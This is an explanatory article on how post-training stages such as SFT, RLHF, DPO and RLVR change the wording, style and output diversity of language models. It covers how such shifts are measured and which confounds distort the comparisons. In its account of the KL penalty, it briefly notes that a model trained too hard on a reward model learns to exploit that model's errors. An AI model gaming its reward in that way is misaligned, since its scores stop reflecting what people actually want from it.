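# How post-training changes the vocabulary, style and variety of language model text

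## What are base models, chat models and post-training?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example conversations, judgements of which answers are better, and tasks whose answers a program can check. This produces a chat model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Papers also call chat models "instruct models" or "aligned models".

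Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and it also changes the model's prose. Chat models favour certain words, phrases and sentence patterns, and their answers to a given question tend to be more alike than a base model's. Researchers have tried to measure these changes, trace them to particular training stages and data, and find out whether the values a model expresses change along with its style.

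### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and pretraining increases the average logarithm of that product over the corpus. To write, the model draws a token at random according to the probabilities it computed for the next token, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable token.

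A model that learned this task perfectly would reproduce the statistics of its corpus. If "crucial" follows a certain context 2% of the time, the model would give it a probability of 2% in that context. The contents of the corpus therefore matter a good deal, but outsiders don't know them for most leading models. OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from the public archive Common Crawl make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%.

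The OLMo 3 base model has had no assistant training in the usual sense, but its training data was not a plain sample of human writing and included a fair number of assistants' answers. The team used a classifier to score web pages for quality and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, so pages that resembled a chatbot's answers presumably had a better chance of being included. Base training ended with smaller, more selective mixes. One mix of 100 billion tokens contained about 6% instruction data and about 8% step-by-step reasoning, much of it the output of other language models.

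### One prompt, two models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a chat model respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar facts about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

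Sometimes a base model does not answer a question at all. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives an example in which Ministral-3-8B Base, asked for three causes of the First World War, produced an imitation of a homework-help website, with user names, timestamps and a heading for answers. The model produced this because its training corpus contained similar text following passages like the prompt.

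Developers also format a chat model's input with a chat template, a set of special markers around each turn of the conversation that show where the user's words end and the model's answer should begin. Base models usually get plain text. The University of New Mexico team followed this practice, so their two models differed in input format as well as in training. Some researchers give the base model a hint instead. In *Value Drifts*, for example, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) appended "Response:" to each question.

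### The stages of post-training

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** usually comes first. The model trains on prompts paired with example answers and learns to imitate the answers. It still predicts the next token, as before, but only the answer's tokens count toward the objective. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired contractors to fine-tune InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later recipes. Current datasets are much larger and mostly synthetic. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning and answers generated mostly by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. When the examples come from a model, SFT teaches that model's style along with its skills.

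**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a language model on people's comparisons between answers instead of on example answers. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts. They used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In this model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. The language model then wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable. The score applies to the whole answer and doesn't identify which words were responsible for it. It is also noisy, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

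The standard objective for this step is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy from before the step began. "Expected reward" means the average score over the prompts and over the answers that π itself generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved away from π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer)], over answers drawn from π

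An answer that both models give equally often adds nothing to this average. An answer that the new model gives eight times as often as the reference adds log 8, or about 2.1. The average is zero when the two models give every answer equally often, and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much the reward is reduced as the new model moves away from the reference. At β = 0.1, that eightfold increase lowers the reward by about 0.2 points. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to get a higher score.

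Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained too hard to maximise the reward learns to exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty is also the only part of the objective that encourages variety. Expected reward is the same for a model that repeats one top-scoring answer and one that alternates among several equally good answers. The KL divergence contains the entropy of π, a measure of how widely its probability is spread, with a minus sign, so subtracting the divergence adds a bonus for spread.

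The penalty keeps the model close to whichever reference model is chosen. Ouyang and colleagues measured the distance from the SFT model, and Lambert describes an instruction-tuned model as the most common choice. With such a reference, the style changes already made by SFT are not penalized, but a return to the base model's style would be. InstructGPT's developers also added a separate term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text, but they did so to repair drops in performance on standard benchmarks.

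**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution to the objective above to turn preferences into a training signal. Each training item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. DPO computes how much each answer's probability has risen or fallen relative to the reference model, and trains the model to widen the gap between these changes in favor of the chosen answer, with β again as a scaling factor. Because only the gap matters, the chosen answer can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further.

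The "preference" doesn't have to come from a person. For the reasoning version of OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answers to 200,000 prompts from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. A model trained on such pairs learns whatever distinguishes the two models' answers, which may include phrasing as well as the quality of the reasoning.

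**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** uses prompts whose answers a program can check. In OLMo 3, a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass tests, and for instructions with explicit constraints, a script checks each constraint. These checks don't assess how well the text is written. The label is a little misleading for OLMo 3, because about a fifth of the prompts in the reasoning model's final stage were general chat, where another language model graded the answers between 0 and 1.

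Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty from this stage, as many developers of reasoning models now do. That removes the explicit bonus for variety, though the model does not necessarily change much from its starting point. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the starting model, apparently because it learns from answers the model already produces.

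The order of stages is a convention, and some models depart from it. DeepSeek R1 went through reinforcement learning, then SFT on a filtered set of the resulting answers, then reinforcement learning again. Apertus 1.5, one of the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO. In several 2026 recipes, developers train a set of specialist models and then train one final model to match them all. A finding about the DPO stage of one model may therefore not apply to another model that was trained differently before DPO.

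### Moved averages and narrowed range

Post-training can change a model's prose in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can make a word or construction more or less common across many answers, and it can make answers to the same prompt more alike.

Post-training can change a model's typical wording or style without changing how much its answers vary, and it can reduce that variation without changing the average. If a chat model writes "utilize" wherever its base model would have written "use", and is otherwise identical, "utilize" becomes much more common, but a hundred answers to one prompt differ from each other as much as before. A diversity score would miss this change. If a base model's answers range from 20 to 600 words and average 200, while the chat model's answers are all 200 words long, the average length stays the same but the variation in length disappears. A list of overused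 words would not detect that loss.

Post-training can make a model's answers more alike in content without making their wording less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers per prompt from OLMo 3 models on 15 tasks. They measured semantic diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings. It fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two finished chat models. Lexical diversity, measured by counting distinct word sequences, held steady or rose. The contrast was widest for short stories, where one chat model's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

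Some of the rise in lexical diversity may be due to repetition in the base model's output. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and base models tend to get stuck in repetitive loops at low temperatures. The fall in semantic diversity is harder to explain by the low temperature, which would ordinarily make the base model's answers more alike and so shrink the measured gap.

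### Three kinds of reference text

Researchers can tell whether a chat model overuses a word only by comparing its output with other text. They use three kinds of reference text, each to answer a different question.

Comparing a model's output with its pretraining corpus shows how far the model's usage has departed from that text. This is only possible when the corpus is public. The comparison also mixes registers, so an answer to a medical question will differ from a trillion tokens of web pages and code for reasons unrelated to post-training.

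Matched human writing is text that people wrote for the same task as the model, ideally in response to the same prompt. Comparing the two shows how the model's prose differs from a person's, which is the difference readers notice, but it doesn't show whether that difference arose in pretraining or later.

Comparing a chat model's output with its base model's isolates the effect of post-training, because the two models share everything up to that point. However, the base model's output depends heavily on prompt format and temperature, and it may already carry traces of other chat models, as OLMo 3 illustrates.

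The usual measure is a frequency ratio, the rate of a feature in the model's output divided by its rate in the reference text. Ratios from different references can be combined by multiplying them. For example, if a word occurs once per 10,000 words in human answers, twice in base-model answers and eight times in chat-model answers, the chat model uses it eight times as often as people do. The base model already used it twice as often as people, and post-training multiplied that rate by four. Researchers who compared the chat model only with human answers might attribute the whole eightfold difference to post-training.

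### Which models researchers can study

Comparing a chat model with its base model requires access to both, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no public base versions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from families whose developers have released base models, especially Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Even in these families, some models, such as Qwen 3 32B, have no released base version. A public base model also lets researchers run the post-training themselves and change one part of it at a time. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, trained the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on different datasets.

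A researcher who compares only a base model and the finished chat model can tell that post-training changed something, but not which stage changed it. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, let the researcher compare stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses several model families with public checkpoints between stages, including Tülu, Zephyr and six OLMo models in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Apertus also has checkpoints for each stage and known training data. OLMo is the most useful for studying style because its developers have published the pretraining corpus, the data for each post-training stage and a checkpoint after each one, and OLMo 3 adds several lines of post-training from the same base. A researcher who finds an overused phrase can look for the checkpoint where it first became common, then search the examples that the model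 had just trained on.

However, open models may be poor guides to commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin construction of the "not X but Y" type, a known habit of chatbot prose. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, while commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times, or roughly 2.5 to 9 times as often. The paper also tested twelve open checkpoints of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, seven of them post-trained, including versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3. Ten of the twelve used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, about half the human rate or less, so anyone who studied only those models would have had little reason to suspect the habit.

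## How is a shift in style measured, and what can distort the measurement?

The simplest measure of style is a rate, such as 2.4 uses of a word per 10,000 characters. Researchers can also compare whole vocabularies, look for passages that also occur in a corpus, or score how much a set of answers varies. Two models can look very different on one measure and nearly identical on another. The results depend about as much on how researchers prompt the models and select the output as on the formula they choose.

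### Rates and ratios

Researchers usually state a word's rate per million words:

rate = 1,000,000 × occurrences of the word / total number of words

Instead of a frequency ratio, some papers report a percentage increase, which is the ratio minus one, times 100.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) found that the word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in a base model's continuations of medical abstracts and 51.4 times per million in the chat model's. They report the increase as 8,343%, a ratio of about 84.

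That ratio probably depends on a single occurrence. The samples held roughly two million words per model, and the base rates in the paper's list of top words are all close to whole multiples of 0.61, so 0.6 most likely means that the base model wrote "nuanced" once. Two occurrences would have made the ratio 42, and none would have left it undefined. The usual 95% interval for a count of one runs from 0.03 to 5.6 occurrences, which gives ratios from about 15 to more than 3,000. "Nuanced" clearly became much more common, but we can't tell from these data whether it became 20 times or 500 times as common.

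A list sorted by ratio tends to contain many words that are rare in the base model's text. Of the 19 words that Juzek and Ward print, 14 have the same base rate of 0.6. They attribute one of these, "radar", to a few abstracts about radar, a topic that the chat model took up and the base model didn't. Researchers can reduce this distortion by requiring a minimum number of occurrences or by adding one to every count. Adding one would roughly halve the ratio for "nuanced".

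Averaging ratios across features can distort the measurement further, because one very large ratio can dominate the average. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) averages the ratios of 24 features, including headings, lists and stock phrases. One small OLMo chat model had an average of 105, but its ratio for headings was about 2,097, which contributes about 87 of the 105. Even in milder cases, a plain average is skewed upwards, since a doubling (2) and a halving (0.5) average to 1.25 rather than 1. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this skew.

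### Divergence between whole vocabularies

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities of all words at once. It builds on the KL divergence, which becomes infinite if one text contains a word that the other lacks. To avoid that, it compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for texts with no words in common.

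On this scale the rise of "nuanced" adds about 0.000024. If "the" fell from 6% of all words to 5%, its frequency ratio would be an unremarkable 0.83, but it would add about 0.00033, fourteen times as much. Divergence depends on how much probability has moved, so a word that makes up only 0.005% of the text can't add much to it.

Divergence is also far more stable than the ratio for rare words. If the base model had never written "nuanced", the ratio would be undefined, while the word's contribution to the divergence would rise only from 0.000024 to 0.000026. Ratios are therefore better for finding the words a reader might notice, and divergence for estimating how much of the vocabulary has shifted. However, two samples from the same model never match exactly, so the divergence between them is always above zero. A researcher needs to know that background value before interpreting a small difference.

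### Overlap with a corpus

Word counts ignore word order. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, instead look for word sequences that also occur in a large body of human text. For each position i in a text of N words, they find the longest sequence starting there that appears anywhere in the corpus, and call its length ℓᵢ. The score is the mean of these lengths:

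overlap = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

Long matches have a disproportionate effect on the mean. A matching passage of 100 words contributes 100 from its first word, 99 from its second and so on, for a total of 5,050, which raises the mean of a 400-word text by more than 12. Text from a model that recites a licence agreement would therefore appear very close to human writing. Anand and colleagues also report the share of words that fall inside matches of at least ten words, which grows only in proportion to a passage's length.

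### Variety within a set of answers

Distinct-n measures lexical diversity as the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) in a text divided by the total number of n-grams. It falls as texts get longer, because words recur. A source that picks at random from 1,000 equally likely words would have a distinct-1 of about 0.95 over 100 words and 0.63 over 1,000, even though the source is the same.

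Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams correct for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number that random picking would produce:

EAD = different n-grams / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

V is the number of possible n-grams and C is the number in the text. With the correction, the random source scores about 1 at either length. The correction is only approximate because real words are not equally likely. Karouzos and colleagues average the corrected score over sequences of one to five words.

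Measures of semantic diversity start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Mean embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, averaged over all pairs of answers. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different answers there are. It puts them in a table of n rows and n columns, divides every entry by n, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1:

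Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 for sixteen identical answers and 16 for sixteen entirely dissimilar ones. If the answers fall into four unrelated groups of four identical answers, the Vendi score is 4 and the mean distance between answers is already 0.8. Going from four kinds of answer to sixteen quadruples the Vendi score but raises the mean distance only to 1. Both measures can miss differences between texts that the embedding model wasn't trained to detect.

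Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of texts, x and y, using a similarity function k:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is the average similarity between them. The choice of k determines which differences MMD can detect. If k is the dot product of two embeddings, the formula compares only the average embedding of each set, so a chat model whose answers all cluster around the base model's average would score zero. If k is a Gaussian function, which falls off with distance, MMD also detects this narrowing.

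### Detector scores

An AI-text detector is a classifier trained to separate machine-written from human-written text. Researchers report either its average score or the percentage of texts that score above a threshold, often 0.5. Anand and colleagues treat the result as a measure of how separable two styles are, not as proof of who wrote a text. This is sensible, since a detector trained mostly on chat-model output may label a base model's text human-written simply because it doesn't sound like an assistant. The percentage of texts flagged is also a poor measure of how far a style has shifted, because once a detector flags nearly every text, the style can shift much further without changing the percentage.

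### Prompts and sampling

Any prompt affects a base model and a chat model differently. A chat model given raw text may begin with a remark to the user, and a base model given a chat template may copy the template's boilerplate. Anand and colleagues therefore wrote separate prompts. The base model received the first 75 to 100 tokens of a human text, in some genres under a line such as "The following is a short story." The chat model received a request that named the genre and topic and required it to begin with the text's first 50 tokens. The base model had more human prose to imitate, while the chat model had more information about the task, and either difference could affect style.

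Instructions alone can change a model's style considerably. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) asked models to continue human texts, usually with a short instruction. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its English style resembled that of several GPT-4 models more than its own style under the short instruction. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Yun and colleagues in which the chat template itself reduced diversity. Running both of the models being compared under both prompt formats would show how much of the difference between them comes from the prompt.

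Length also affects measures other than distinct-n. Cutting answers short removes closing formulas such as "in conclusion", and longer answers have more room for headings. Anand and colleagues kept only model texts within 20% of the length of the human continuation. This makes the texts comparable, but if a chat model usually writes longer answers, the filter keeps only those that are unusually short for it.

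Temperature changes word frequencies directly. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a word has a probability of 2% and its only alternative has 98%, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the word's probability to 0.04%, a fiftyfold change without any training. Broad measures of style may be less sensitive to temperature. Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference between temperatures 0 and 1, although GPT-3.5 Turbo in text-completion mode did very well in English at 1 and came second to last at 0.

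Base models also produce more broken text, which can lower distinct-n if it loops or raise it if it is gibberish. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) tried to solve this with a score made of two factors. The first is how hard an answer is for a base model to predict from the other answers to the same prompt. The second is how plausible the answer is on its own under the same model, so that noise doesn't count as variety. Random noise scored only 0.05 with Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, but scrambled answers built on several templates scored 0.29, higher than coherent answers of several kinds (0.19).

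Most researchers filter the output instead, often with a chat model. Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o remove loops and commentary from both models' continuations and return the cleaned text, which may therefore include some of GPT-4o's own wording. Anand and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to select base-model texts that stayed coherent. Such filters make the base model look better than it is in ordinary use. They may also make it look more like a chat model if they treat an unusual style as a fault.

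### A reference corpus with the wrong mix

A model can reproduce every register perfectly and still appear to overuse headings and lists. In the following invented example, a corpus has three registers, and the figures are occurrences per 1,000 words.

| Text | Share of corpus | Headings | List items | Semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and how-to pages | 10% | 8 | 15 | 0.5 |
| News | 40% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
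| Fiction and conversation | 50% | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model answering only how-to questions | – | 8 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Frequency ratio, model to whole corpus | – | 8 | 5 | 0.25 |

The model writes how-to answers exactly as people write how-to pages. Compared with the whole corpus, though, its answers contain eight times as many headings, five times as many list items and a quarter as many semicolons. These differences come entirely from the choice of questions. If the answers were compared with how-to pages alone, every ratio would be 1.

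Mahapatra calls this "context shift" and considers it the main source of extreme ratios. The paper can't test this because it compares answers to prompts with a random sample of documents. Comparing the answers with matched human writing would separate the two effects, because both sets of text would have the same register.

Researchers may also compare a model's output with the wrong corpus. Mahapatra used the Pile, a public collection of training text, as a stand-in for the unknown training data of Llama, Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Anand and colleagues searched public text from before 2023, which they describe as a proxy for pretraining data. Even when the source data is published, researchers can be misled if they ignore how the developers sampled it. Ettinger and colleagues collected 8.14 trillion tokens of web text for OLMo 3, but the training mix had 4.51 trillion and gave much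 more weight to science, mathematics and software. A word's rate in the collected pages therefore differs from its rate in the training mix.

The date of the reference text also matters, because the web is changing. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted em dashes on web pages published after ChatGPT's release and found 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11.2 in early 2026. A chat model that used 30 per 10,000 words would use them 5.2 times as often as the older pages, but 2.7 times as often as the newer ones.

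### AI text in base-model training data

Recent base models were probably trained on a good deal of text written by chat models, which makes them an imperfect baseline for measuring the effects of post-training. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which is a rough estimate of its false-positive rate. That share rose to 4.7% in the second half of 2024 and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. Across all domains, the detector flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026. Among pages in that collection published since ChatGPT's release, it flagged more than a third.

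OLMo 3's main web data comes from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and stops at the end of 2024. Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, so the AI-written share of the raw crawl was probably well below 4.7%. The quality filter, trained partly on chatbot conversations, may have raised that share in the text it kept. Even 1% of the web text in the final mix would be 45 billion tokens.

Developers add far more machine-written text on purpose. After its main pretraining, OLMo 3 trained on a 100-billion-token mix in which about 57.5 billion tokens came from sources labelled synthetic. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages, and Qwen2.5 wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, also lists instruction data and synthetic mathematics among the sources for the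 same stage of training.

Base models pick up habits from instruction data. In a small-scale test, Ettinger and colleagues left the chat template's special markers in this data, and the resulting models consistently wrote the markers in their output. The models' score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the grading program could no longer find the answers. The developers removed the markers and kept the instruction data.

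If a base model already writes a little like an assistant, comparing it with its chat model understates the total effect of assistant-style text on the chat model's prose. It can also create a false trend. If the gap between base and chat models shrinks from one generation to the next, post-training may be changing style less, or the newer base model may already write more like an assistant. Milička and colleagues prefer an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, as a relatively uncontaminated example, because they can't rule out that newer ones such as Llama trained on other models' output. But davinci-002 differs from current models in its data and abilities, so comparing it with them mixes the effects of post-training with those of several years of other changes.

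### How much human text varies by itself

A person's style varies within a text, so a difference between model and human writing is hard to interpret without knowing how large that variation is. Milička and colleagues estimate it by splitting human texts in two. They give the model the first 500 words to continue, then compare its continuation with what the human author wrote next.

They score each passage on dimensions of style developed by the linguist Douglas Biber. For English, 67 grammatical and lexical features combine into six dimensions, such as narrative against non-narrative. On each dimension, the benchmark divides the average difference between human and model continuations by a measure of human variation:

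b = mean(human second part − model continuation) / SE(human second part − human first part)

SE is the standard error, the uncertainty in an average, and is estimated by repeatedly resampling the texts. The model's overall score is the square root of the sum of its squared b values across dimensions.

In English, the second parts of the human texts scored on average 1.5 points lower than the openings on Biber's first dimension, meaning they were less conversational and more informational. A researcher who compared the model's continuation with the opening might have attributed that shift to the model. In Czech, none of the human shifts was statistically significant.

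The score b increases with the number of texts because its divisor, the standard error, shrinks. Suppose human differences have a standard deviation of 5 points and a model is off by 2. With 400 texts, the standard error is 0.25 and b is 8. With 1,600 texts, b is 16, even though the model writes the same way. The score can rank models on one corpus, but scores from corpora of different sizes, such as the English and Czech ones, are not directly comparable. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would remove this dependence on sample size.

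Since b uses an average, it can also miss a loss of variety. A model that made half its texts more narrative and the other half less narrative by the same amount would score zero. Milička and colleagues therefore also plot texts individually. In those plots, a number of texts from Llama 3.1's chat model had almost the same scores on two dimensions, while the corresponding texts from its base model were spread out.

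## Is chat-model text further from human text than base-model text is?

When a base model and its chat version continue the same human-written opening, the chat model's text shares less wording with existing human writing, and AI detectors flag it far more often. One 2026 paper concludes that post-training makes no significant difference to style, but its statistical test had little chance of detecting one. Comparisons of single tokens give less clear evidence of a difference, because a chat model and its base model agree on most of them.

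### The same openings, continued three ways

Anand and colleagues took the openings of 500 human texts, 100 from each of five genres and nearly all from before ChatGPT. For each opening, they compared what the human author wrote next with continuations of similar length by a base model and its chat version. They searched about 600 billion tokens of public text from before 2023 for matching word sequences. In the table, "match length" is the overlap score, in words, and "long matches" is the share of words inside matches of ten words or more.

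| Genre | Match length: human | Base | Chat | Long matches: human | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 65% | 38% | 24% |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 68% | 26% | 12% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 52% | 13% | 8% |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 55% | 25% | 12% |

Both measures fall from human to base to chat text in every genre. The drop from human to base is hard to interpret because the searched text includes the collections that the abstracts, stories and essays came from, so some human passages presumably matched copies of themselves. A new essay by a person would also score lower than one already in the corpus, so the drop is partly due to the base model's text being new.

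The step from base to chat is more informative, because both models wrote new text. Match length fell by about 30% for abstracts and news, 24% for stories, 15% for essays and only 6% for opinion pieces. The comparison still favours the base model in one way, because it was given more of each original text and so was more likely to reproduce one it had memorised.

Detectors show a much wider gap. Pangram, the most accurate of the seven detectors in the study, flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, the next most accurate, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag chat-model text more often than base-model text, and it also flagged a good deal of human text.

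The base-model rates cover only texts that passed Claude's coherence check, and this filtering may have narrowed the gap. The rates also don't prove that base-model text is close to human text, since detectors may respond mainly to an assistant's style.

Prompt format accounts for part of the gap. Anand and colleagues repeated the detector comparison on three model pairs, giving both models in each pair the same raw-text prompt. The chat model's detection rate was still higher than the base model's by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. The average gap on Pangram in the main test was 89 points, so prompt format may matter little for Gemma and a great deal for Qwen. However, chat models write worse when continuing raw text, which could also lower their detection rates.

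### One direction inside the model

Anand and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the style. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over text from a base model, did the same for its chat version, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a combination of the numbers that separates the two models. They then removed that component from the chat model's calculations as it generated text.

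Removing a single internal direction that differs between chat and base model lowered the share of texts that the detector Pangram flagged by more than 70 percentage points in seven of eleven chat models. Removing random directions instead, which was tested on four of the models, lowered it by at most 1.6 points. Much of what Pangram detects in those seven models' text therefore depends on this one difference, which is good evidence that post-training introduced or at least strengthened what it detects.

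For Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, removing the direction lowered the rate by only about 6 points. Tulu 3 has the same base model as Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B chat model, whose rate fell by 73 points, so the difference must come from how their developers post-trained them. Tulu 3's style may be spread over several directions, or may depend on them in a way that subtraction can't undo. This matters for the rest of the evidence because OLMo and Tulu, the families whose training stages are easiest to study, may have style built into the network differently from other chat models.

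### A study that found no difference

Mahapatra compared four base models with their chat versions and concluded that alignment training is not the cause of the "AI voice". Each model wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 essay prompts, such as a request to analyse the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. The table gives each model's average frequency ratio over the 24 features.

| Model pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, chat | Change | p-value |
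|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. All four p-values are far above 0.05, even though the average rose thirteenfold in one pair and more than doubled in two others.

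The reason is that one or two features dominate each average. Suppose one feature's ratio rises by X and the other 23 don't change. The average rise is X/24. The standard deviation of the 24 changes is X/√24, and dividing by √24 again gives the standard error of the average, which is also X/24. A t-test, the usual test for a difference between averages, divides the average by its standard error. Here the result is 1 however large X is, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.33, so even a millionfold rise would not be statistically significant.

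The OLMo pair is close to this case, since headings account for most of its average. A t-test based on the published averages and largest ratios gives a p-value of about 0.27, close to the paper's 0.26. The 95% interval for the rise in the average runs from roughly −80 to +280. The data are compatible with both no change and a more than thirtyfold increase, so they can't show that post-training has no effect. Showing that would require an interval that excludes every change large enough to matter.

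Combining the four pairs doesn't settle the question either. Even a rise in all four would give a p-value of 0.125 in a sign test, which counts only rises and falls.

Mahapatra's own figures show signs of a post-training effect. The largest ratio for any feature in the OLMo base model was 99, while the chat model's ratio for headings was 2,097. Since both ratios use the same reference text, the chat model must have used headings at least 21 times as often as its base model.

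The average fell from base model to chat model in only one of the four pairs, Llama 3.1, and that fall was due to a single phrase. The base model's ratio for "delve into" was 178, which contributes more than half of its average of 12.39. Without that phrase, the base model's average would be about 5 and the chat model's at least 7, so the average would have risen in all four pairs. The Mistral comparison has a different weakness, because Mahapatra compared version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the chat model.

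With 1,000 texts from each model, Mahapatra could have tested, for each feature separately, whether the chat model used it more often than its base model did. This would have been far more sensitive than averaging the features first.

### Essay prompts and self-reinforcing structure

Mahapatra's alternative explanation has two parts. The first is context shift, the mismatch between what people ask chatbots for and the mix of documents in a corpus. The evidence supports part of this argument. The base models given the essay prompts also had average ratios of about 3 to 12, so a large departure from a corpus average is not by itself a sign of post-training.

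The choice of corpus matters just as much. Mahapatra compared OLMo with Dolma, the OLMo family's training corpus, and most other models with the Pile. Markdown headings were about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the Pile sample, so OLMo's ratio for headings, which was 2,097 against Dolma, would have been about 2.6 against the Pile.

But context shift can't explain a difference between a base model and a chat model given the same prompts. It also can't easily explain the results of Anand and colleagues, who fixed the genre and opening of every text. It may not even fully explain why the base models differ from the corpus. Pythia 410M, a small base model trained on the Pile before ChatGPT existed, had an average ratio of only 1.13 on the same essay prompts. It may have been too weak to write a proper essay, or the newer base models may have picked up some of their habits from chatbot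 text in their training data.

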